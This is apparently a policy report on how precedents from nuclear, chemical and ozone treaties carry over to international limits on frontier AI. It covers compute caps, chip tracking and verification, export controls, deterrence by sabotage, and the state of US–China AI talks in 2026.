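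No nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none has joined since. France predicted in 2017 that the treaty would "not lead to any weapons being dismantled", and so far none have been dismantled because of it.

The landmine ban achieved most of its results by disarming its own members, who owned tens of millions of mines. The nuclear ban could not do this because its members owned no nuclear weapons, and nearly all had already promised under the NPT not to acquire them. Supporters hope that stigma will build up over decades and make banks, allies and voters less willing to support nuclear arsenals. This may happen, but the landmine record suggests that stigma weakens when a government feels threatened, which is also when it is most likely to want nuclear weapons.

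### Making it expensive to stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Its members agreed to stop buying these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop selling to them by 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals. A country could avoid these trade restrictions without joining if it showed that it obeyed the limits.

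In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explained how such a rule can make a treaty spread. Suppose a country loses 3 units by joining, after subtracting what it gains from its own restraint. Members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each outsider loses 1 unit for every member.

| Members already in | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
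| 0 | 0 | 3 | Stay out |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Stay out |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | No difference |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Join |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | Join |

Once an agreement has more than three members, states are better off joining than staying out. Each new member then increases what the remaining states lose by staying out, so they all join. Below that tipping point, the first few members are worse off for joining, and few others join them.

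A treaty can get past the tipping point by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it. If it starts with five members, a country that left would face four trade bans and lose 4 units to save 3, so none would leave. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption.

Every UN member had joined the protocol by 2009. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics and cars, joined in 1992, and its exposure to the trade rules was probably one reason. Money also mattered. In 1990 the members set up a fund to help poorer countries comply, and planned to raise its initial budget from $160 million to $240 million if China and India joined. Both joined within two years. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made joining cheaper. The trade penalty's effect is hard to measure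 because members rarely had to impose it, as with other threats that work.

### When the refuser is too large

The tipping argument changes if one country is much bigger than the others. Suppose there are nine small countries and one large one, and each small country's trade with the large one is worth 6 units. If the large country stays out, a small country that joins pays the usual 3 and loses that trade, for a total of 9. Staying out costs it only 8 even if the other eight small countries have joined, so it stays out and the treaty never spreads.

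The large country has even less reason to join. If it loses 0.2 units from each small country's trade ban, it loses 1.8 from all nine, which is less than the 3 it would lose by joining. But if the large country joins first, its ban alone takes 6 units from each country still outside, and the others join too. The Montreal Protocol included the United States and the main European economies from the start.

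Trade restrictions are less effective against a refusing state that is the main producer. Treaty members can't hurt it much by refusing to sell it something it makes itself, and if they stop buying from it, they may run short. Their own industries will then press for exemptions. By contrast, CFC makers in countries that joined the Montreal Protocol had reason to support trade restrictions that kept out competitors who ignored the limits.

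Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention has barred its members since 2000 from trading listed chemicals with non-members. These chemicals have industrial uses but can also go into weapons. The rule may have had its greatest effect on the United States. American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect in 1997.

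The trade rule has done less to move governments that have a strategic reason to refuse. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan still don't belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt links its decision to stay out to Israel's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which matters far more to Egypt than access to a few chemicals. Syria put up with the trade rule for 13 years and joined only when the United States threatened air strikes.

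### Denying the inputs

Members of a suppliers' club agree not to sell what a dangerous programme needs, so they don't have to change the refuser's mind. Unlike sanctions on a named state, the club's rules can apply to any buyer that fails to meet the conditions. The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group apply common guidelines through their own export laws. Since 1992 they have generally supplied reactors and nuclear fuel only if the buyer accepts inspection of all its nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers are exempt from this condition.

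The Nuclear Suppliers Group has trouble holding its members to its export rules when they want to help a friendly country. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to make an exception for India, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China, which joined the group in 2004, kept building reactors in Pakistan and said that an earlier agreement covered them. The group also has difficulty disciplining a member because it decides by consensus.

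Suppliers outside the club are another weakness. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, partly through a factory in Malaysia and traders in Dubai. Controlling most of the supply may not be enough, because if members make 95 percent of the world's output of a part, a programme that needs 1 percent can still get all of it from the other 5 percent. The club would need to control more than 99 percent, or watch the outside suppliers closely. A club of AI chip suppliers would have to do the same.

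Governments can also try to intercept goods in transit. In December 2002 Spanish sailors boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States let it continue because no law prohibited the sale. President Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative the next year. More than 100 governments have endorsed it, promising to use their existing powers to search suspicious cargo. Panama, Liberia and other countries with large shipping registers have agreed to respond quickly to American requests to board their ships.

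The Proliferation Security Initiative has no staff and creates no new right to stop ships on the high seas. Its supporters cite the 2003 seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, though officials disagreed about whether the initiative deserved the credit. China has never endorsed it, so North Korea can still move goods across their shared land border and along China's coast.

### What brings late joiners in

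France and China stayed out of the NPT for more than 20 years, and China called the treaty discriminatory. Both joined in 1992 as recognised nuclear-weapon states, so they did not have to give up any warheads. Joining required even less of France, which had said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a member.

The benefits of membership had grown by then. The Cold War was over, inspectors had just uncovered Iraq's secret programme, and the members were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty. China was also trying to end its isolation after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and the United States was complaining about its nuclear exports. France announced in June 1991 that it would join. China, then the only recognised nuclear power that had not committed to joining, followed two months later. The timing suggests that it did not want to be the only one left outside, but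 the other pressures make it impossible to say how much this mattered.

Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not immediately change China's behavior. In the mid-1990s a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for centrifuges at a plant that was not open to international inspectors. China promised in 1996 to stop helping such plants, after the United States had threatened sanctions. India, which could join the treaty only by giving up its nuclear weapons, has shown no interest.

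Lebanon, a more recent late joiner, became a member of the Mine Ban Treaty in May 2026, during a conflict, after citing its security situation as an obstacle for about two decades. It had said in 2009 that it had never produced or exported antipersonnel mines, and its land is badly contaminated, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). It therefore had less to give up than Poland or Finland believed they had, and it could hope for help with clearance.

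These cases suggest that states join late when the treaty requires little of them and staying out has become awkward. Treaty drafters can make joining easier by offering money or extra time, as they did in the Montreal Protocol. They can also grant a special status, but other members of the NPT still often complain about the privileges it gives five countries.

### Choosing a method

Waiting for consensus is sensible if the rule would be worthless without the refusing state and that state might accept some version of it. If the state's proposals never get closer to a limit, the others lose little by starting talks elsewhere, provided they leave it a way to join.

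A treaty among willing states works best when its members have the weapon and can safely give it up whatever the refuser does. It can also help with states that care about their reputation and don't much need the weapon. It is fragile for members that border a well-armed refuser, so they may need military help to make up for the weapon they give up.

Penalizing states that stay out of an agreement works only if the goods involved are traded in large amounts, the biggest markets join from the start, and members are willing to lose some trade themselves. A suppliers' club needs a few suppliers that control nearly all of something hard to replace and that apply its rules to friendly states too.

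If the state that refuses is both the largest market and the main producer, trade bans and technology denial will hurt the agreement's members more than they hurt that state. The members can still limit themselves, but to restrain the state that refuses, they will have to offer it something it wants.

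## Where weapons precedents do and do not carry over to AI

The United States and China lead in advanced AI and are its largest markets, so other countries have little hope of forcing limits on them with trade bans or a suppliers' club. Proposed limits mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A company trains such a model by running enormous numbers of calculations on thousands of specialised chips, usually for months. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Researchers use the term "compute" for the chips and data centres that do this work.

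### When the strongest states are reluctant

In most earlier cases, strong states pressed a weaker one, but no outside power has that kind of leverage over the United States or China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) noted that lawmakers in both countries seemed to be backing away from ambitious AI rules because each country feared falling behind the other.

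Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent. Neither could compel the other, so each limited its own missiles in return for limits on its rival's. But a country that is behind has little reason to accept a freeze. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how technology affects arms control, observed that China seemed unwilling to consider limits until it caught up with the United States. If the same is true of AI, the country that is ahead will have to offer more than a freeze.

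The record on sanctions is therefore little help between these two countries. They could still use sanctions together against smaller states that tried to build what both had given up.

### What inspectors could count

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, and every kilogram Iran ships to Russia reduces Iran's stockpile by a kilogram. Inspectors can also test for the traces that enrichment leaves. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no obvious equivalent to these traces in AI.

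Inspectors can count chips much as they count centrifuges, but they can't count copies of a model. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about a terabyte and fit on a drive smaller than a phone. If a government handed over a model, nobody could prove that it hadn't kept a copy.

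Judging what a model can do is also harder than measuring uranium enrichment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that weapons inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check. Researchers are studying what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence the whole field would accept.

Once a model's weights exist, other governments can do little except restrict the chips that run it. Negotiators should therefore aim most limits at hardware and training, before that point.

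### Civilian value and private companies

The NPT could ban nuclear weapons without restricting most of the economy, because nuclear technology has few civilian uses apart from generating electricity. AI chips and models have uses in nearly every industry. A cap on training would make a country give up some of the economic benefits of AI, so its government will want more in return than the help with nuclear power that the NPT promises.

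The IAEA already inspects many privately owned nuclear plants, so private ownership of AI is less of a departure from weapons precedents than it looks. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their companies' nuclear secrets. But according to Vaynman and Volpe, they also saw that inspections would make an attack less likely by showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

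AI companies have more to lose from a leak, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product. Companies also lead AI research, whereas governments built the first nuclear bombs. Before a government can promise other governments that its companies will comply, it needs the legal power to inspect them and stop a training run.

### Two tests for a dual-use technology

Nearly all military technology has some civilian use, so Vaynman and Volpe asked what makes some of it easier to control. They looked at 24 kinds of weapons technology and judged how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. When the two are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more access. They also judged how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. If it is widely used, inspectors who come to check one weapon will learn about many other things, so states are less willing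 to let them in.

Some technologies changed over the years, which gave the study 29 cases:

| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | 2 cases, such as long-range rockets after 1970. Both led to agreements. | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical weapons. Three led to agreements, two of them with intrusive inspections. |
| **Many uses** | 16 cases, such as warships and aircraft. All led to agreements, with limited inspections or none. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and satellites. One led to an agreement, on biological weapons, without verification. |

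Frontier AI does badly on both tests. A military model can use the same chips, training methods and data centres as a civilian one, and a developer can adapt a civilian model for military use with new instructions or a little more training. AI is also spreading through armies and economies because models cost little to copy. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the bottom right of the table, which they call the "dead zone", and they expect efforts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges".

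That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The study counts the lack of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support for the theory, but governments may not have wanted one. AI was not among the 24 technologies, so the forecast is an extrapolation.

A cap on all large training runs would also spare inspectors from having to tell military AI from civilian AI. They would only have to tell very large training runs from other work, which is easier. But the cap would restrict civilian AI too, and companies would still worry about their secrets.

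Governments can also make a technology's military uses easier to tell apart from its civilian ones. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. For AI, governments could confine large training runs to a few registered data centres. A big cluster of chips anywhere else would then be suspicious, whatever its owner said it was for.

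### Where to draw the line

The NPT forbids making a nuclear explosive device, and a test explosion proves that a state has one. Nobody knows at what point an AI model becomes too dangerous to build, so most draft agreements use the amount of computation in training as a proxy for danger, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the drafts. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, another would cap them at 10²⁵, and two would cap them at 10²⁷, a thousand times the strictest limit.

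The choice also determines how much hardware a cheater would have to hide. The table assumes that each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, like Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a unit of computing power.

| Cap on operations | 1,000 chips would reach it in | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
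| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A government would need to hide close to 100,000 chips to break the loosest cap within a year, but it could break the tightest in a month with 1,000. The strictest draft therefore calls for monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would include those at many universities and small firms.

A perfectly enforced cap on the number of operations a model uses might still allow dangerous models. Baker and colleagues point out that showing a model stayed under such a cap is different from showing that it is safe.

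### Five doublings during one negotiation

Iran and the six powers took about 20 months to get from their interim deal in November 2013 to the full agreement in July 2015. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double five times in 20 months. If AI could complete one-hour tasks at the start of talks that long, it could complete 32-hour tasks by the end.

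The measure comes from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a 32-hour result would fail half of the tasks that take skilled people 32 hours. The tasks have clear goals and scoring, so success on them may not carry over to messier work. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

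The length of the tasks a model can do does not measure how dangerous the model is, and a model that can do tasks 32 times as long is not 32 times as capable. The trend may also change. Between 2019 and 2025, task length doubled about every seven months, a rate that would give a sevenfold increase over 20 months.

Even a factor of seven would be awkward for negotiators. The talks with Iran could take 20 months because the interim deal froze the most worrying parts of its programme. AI talks need a similar freeze, or they may produce limits for models that are already obsolete. If the leading developers refuse a freeze, the agreement could let a technical body lower the cap as training becomes more efficient. Reluctant governments would probably resist this, because they would be accepting future limits they had not seen.

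### The case for counting chips

The best reason to think nuclear precedents can work for AI is that so few companies make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. Uranium and nuclear equipment come from many more places, as Baker noted.

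If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. They could do much of that search using records. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

Large data centres are also hard to hide from satellites. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which few buildings that small have. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. This was a single study with only four sites below 10 megawatts, so the threshold is approximate.

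Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways:

- security features inside the chips that record what they run
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

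The technical methods compare the work a company declares with what its chips did. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work on a small computer that both sides trust and check that the results match. They could then use the power readings to see whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' time.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the company declares only 6 million, it has to explain the rest. If the sensors are accurate to within 5 percent, the company could still hide up to 360,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 500 chips running all month. That would hardly matter under a cap of 10²⁷ operations, but it could matter under a cap of 10²⁴.

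Baker's earlier study found that the strongest inspection systems in nuclear arms control had no known major failures. Several began weaker, and governments strengthened nuclear safeguards after inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the main problems of checking AI hardware would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. The record offers limited reassurance because it covers only a few known attempts to cheat and would not include undetected violations.

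Most of the preparation for verifying limits on AI is still to be done. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the verification technologies had not been built or properly tested, and that cheats could probably get around the chip-based methods until those methods improved. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record what goes in and out of a known cluster without either side having to trust the other's chips. The method does not cover undeclared chips.

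### Hidden chips and cheaper training

Researchers could not trace 4.5 million chips to a company, and about 1.1 million of those are in Chinese hands. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each. They say nobody could rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government were trying to conceal them. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

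Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. In a 2025 report for CNAS, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Training is also getting more efficient. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about 27 months and 1,000 in about four and a half years. Their range for each halving was 5 to 14 months, so the drop to 10,000 chips could take 17 to 47 months. They measured performance by how well models predict text, and the compute needed for dangerous abilities may fall at a different rate.

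Developers can save more compute through distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most generated with its R1 model, to train several smaller models. One was about a twentieth of R1's size and kept much of its skill in mathematics and programming. Open weights make it even easier to save compute, because anyone can download a model and modify it instead of training one from scratch.

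These trends weaken some agreements more than others. If an agreement aims to keep a particular level of ability from spreading, the hardware needed to cheat will shrink until inspectors can't find it. Inspectors have a better chance of enforcing a ban on models well beyond today's best, because frontier developers have so far used efficiency gains to do larger training runs. But a fixed cap on computing operations would weaken as each operation achieved more. Limits on AI research itself would slow that decline, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how governments might verify them. Research would be easier to hide than a large training run, however, because it needs far less equipment.

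A chip agreement could therefore buy some years, much as the limits on Iran's centrifuges did, but it couldn't be permanent.

### Chip export controls as leverage

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

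On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need more licences.

If the rule cut off all the rented chips and China could not replace them, China would lose a quarter of its compute, and a job that would have used all of it for nine months would take twelve. The real effect will probably be smaller. Singh reports an unconfirmed claim by a former OpenAI researcher that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale to China.

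Export controls can slow China, but as with other sanctions, they can help in a negotiation only if Washington says what China could do to have them lifted. So far it has mainly used them to keep its lead. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on one suspected smuggling company to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, so the controls already compete with trade policy. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths.

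A better use might be to offer chips in exchange for inspection, much as the NPT offers civilian nuclear technology. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could sell more chips if it could verify what buyers did with them. Renting would be safer than selling, because a supplier can cut off a rented chip in minutes but can't recover one it has shipped. The American rule could support such an offer if Washington granted access to Chinese users who accepted monitoring. China may not want to depend on chips the United States can switch off, so it would probably keep building its own.

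None of this restrains the United States, because its companies design most of the chips and its allies make most of the other things those companies need.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

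*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats the threat of sabotage as a possible default. The threat might be enough if it led countries to avoid provocative projects, and attackers could begin with small steps such as corrupting a rival's model. This approach requires no agreement, so it suits a world of reluctant great powers. It might even make an agreement easier to reach, since a state could accept inspections to show that it had nothing worth attacking.

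Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a RAND commentary. Jason Ross Arnold also questioned it in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that rivals might miss a breakthrough that needed little visible hardware, or attack because they misread what they saw.

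Arnold's worry is serious because a state relying on nuclear deterrence threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, while a saboteur has to act before the dangerous model exists. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is running a forbidden project, and that intelligence agencies would detect 80 percent of real projects but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. About 30 percent of their alarms would be correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a country that had no forbidden project.

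A state that expected more attacks could hide its AI work, as Iraq hid its nuclear work after the raid on Osirak. It could spread its chips over many sites or put them underground, and copies of the model weights kept elsewhere would survive the loss of any one building. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, so a strike on either country's data centres would risk a far worse war than the raid on Osirak did.

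Covert cyberattacks are less dangerous, but they are a confusing threat because a company whose training run fails may not know whether the cause was sabotage, or what it would have to stop doing to avoid another attack. Some governments will probably sabotage rival projects anyway, but the threat is a poor substitute for an agreement. Under an agreement, governments would have to promise not to attack data centres that pass inspection.

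### Biological and cyber agreements

Biological weapons look like a closer precedent for AI in some ways. The equipment is widespread, a small sample can grow into a large stock, and the same research can lead to cures or weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons without requiring inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after joining. Governments spent years on a plan for inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets from companies and defensive research, the same two difficulties that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

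Cyber weapons resemble AI models even more closely, since both are files that people can copy and hide. No treaty limits them, but governments have agreed on some rules about their use. In 2015 a UN expert group that included the United States, Russia and China endorsed a voluntary rule against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December, hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

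The United States and China also agreed in 2015 not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for their companies. Washington had been preparing sanctions before the deal. The security firm FireEye later reported fewer Chinese intrusions, but found that the decline had begun in 2014. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on behaviour for technologies in the dead zone, because outsiders can see an attack more easily than a capability. They acknowledge that, under such rules, other states can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack but not for a model that its developers could no longer control.

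Training a frontier model is like enriching uranium in that both need large facilities and scarce equipment, so nuclear precedents are most useful for deciding who may train which models. The record of cyber and biological weapons is a better guide to what can go wrong after training, because a finished model is more like a computer virus or a germ.

| Part of the precedent | How well it transfers | Consequence for AI talks |
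|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracking equipment | Transfers | Register chips from the factory onwards |
| Finding large sites by satellite | Transfers above about 10,000 chips | Set a cap that a small hidden site can't break quickly |
| Starting with weak inspections and strengthening them | Transfers | Begin with the largest data centres |
| Inspecting private companies | In part | Pass domestic laws first and protect trade secrets |
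| Trading technology for inspection | In part | Offer rented chips, which the supplier can cut off |
| Freezing a programme during talks | In part | Seek a short freeze, or a cap that can change |
| Denying supplies | In part | Expect delay, smuggling and new suppliers |
| A clear line between allowed and forbidden | In part | Use training compute, and review it often |
| Surrendering the weapon | Fails for models | Act before training ends, because copies remain |
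| Separating military from civilian use | Fails | Limit all large training runs, or rule on behaviour |
| Strong states pressing a weaker one | Fails between the leaders | Offer limits on both sides |
| Deterrence by threat of attack | Mostly fails | Protect inspected data centres from sabotage |

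## Designing talks on advanced AI

A limit that binds both the United States and China would have to come from talks that both attend. Several forums discuss AI, but none can impose a rule on either country, and the channel the two have agreed to set up between themselves is only for warnings.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can decide | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue | The two governments | Whatever both accept | First session in September 2026; another planned for 27 November |
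| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and researchers | Nothing binding; the co-chairs write a summary | First meeting scheduled for Geneva in July 2026, second for New York in 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that join China's initiative | Depends on its founding rules | China proposed it in July 2025 |
| AI summits | Invited governments and companies | Voluntary declarations | New Delhi in February 2026 |
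| G20 | Large economies | Joint statements, by consensus | Leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026 |

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The dialogue grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

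The United States and China described their agreement to hold a dialogue differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint. China's commerce ministry said the dialogue was part of the trade consultations that Bessent leads with Vice Premier He Lifeng, and that the first session had already taken place there (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Some reports nevertheless called the November talks "inaugural".

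Neither government defined an incident. American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, while the Chinese announcement referred simply to AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other.

China and the United States also want different outcomes from the dialogue. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with the American dialogue alongside it (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

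Putting trade officials in charge gives the dialogue senior people who already meet often. But a quarrel over chips or tariffs could then halt the safety talks, much as the frozen accounts in Macau stalled the Six-Party Talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggested in May that the two sides discuss chip exports in separate meetings. That would be sensible, although the same officials would still have to handle both.

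### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. A week later, no one had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

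Trump has said very different things about working with Xi on AI. In late September he said he did not want to govern the technology with Xi, because that would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead (Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*). On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). But he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted reasonable rules (The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*). The next day he announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails", without saying what these would be (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

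These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump objects to rules that many countries write together but not to a bargain with Xi. That would favour starting with talks between two parties. He may also not have decided yet.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge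 of military AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue. It is unclear whether they met that day. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said the Chinese could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

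### The wider forums

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue in August 2025, along with a 40-member scientific panel. The dialogue covers only non-military AI, and governments don't negotiate rules there. The United States still voted against the panel when the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. The panel could still help negotiators because its members come from many countries, so its findings about a particular danger would be harder to dismiss as American or Chinese propaganda.

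China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its base. China presents it as a way to share AI with poorer countries and coordinate rules. It could attract states that want cheap technology, but the United States is unlikely to accept limits through an organisation that China founded and hosts.

The AI summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI's risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign the 2025 Paris summit's declaration. Washington endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, but it was voluntary. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, so Trump and Xi's meeting in Miami matters more than any statement the G20 makes there.

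### Four competing designs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that warns of human extinction from AI, wants the United States and China to lead a coalition of countries. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, the strictest limit among the drafts discussed earlier. It would also prohibit research that hastens the development of AI far more capable than humans. MIRI argues that the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but admits that they lack the political will.

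In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional treaty that asks for less at the start than a ban. Developers could train models above a compute threshold, but only with audits of the models, their security and the company's management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A government that doubts the danger may find this easier to sign than a ban. Deciding when to pause would be difficult, because an American institute could judge a Chinese model unsafe when a Chinese institute did not.

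A second design starts with chip suppliers and their allies. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that members regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries and keep outsiders from undercutting them, partly by controlling chips. This needs the suppliers' agreement but not China's. On a visit to Beijing in November 2026, the foreign minister of the Netherlands, home to the chip-machine maker ASML, opposed an American bill to tighten controls on exports to China. He also endorsed a UN role in governing military AI, according to Elbalad News, an Egyptian outlet citing the South China Morning Post.

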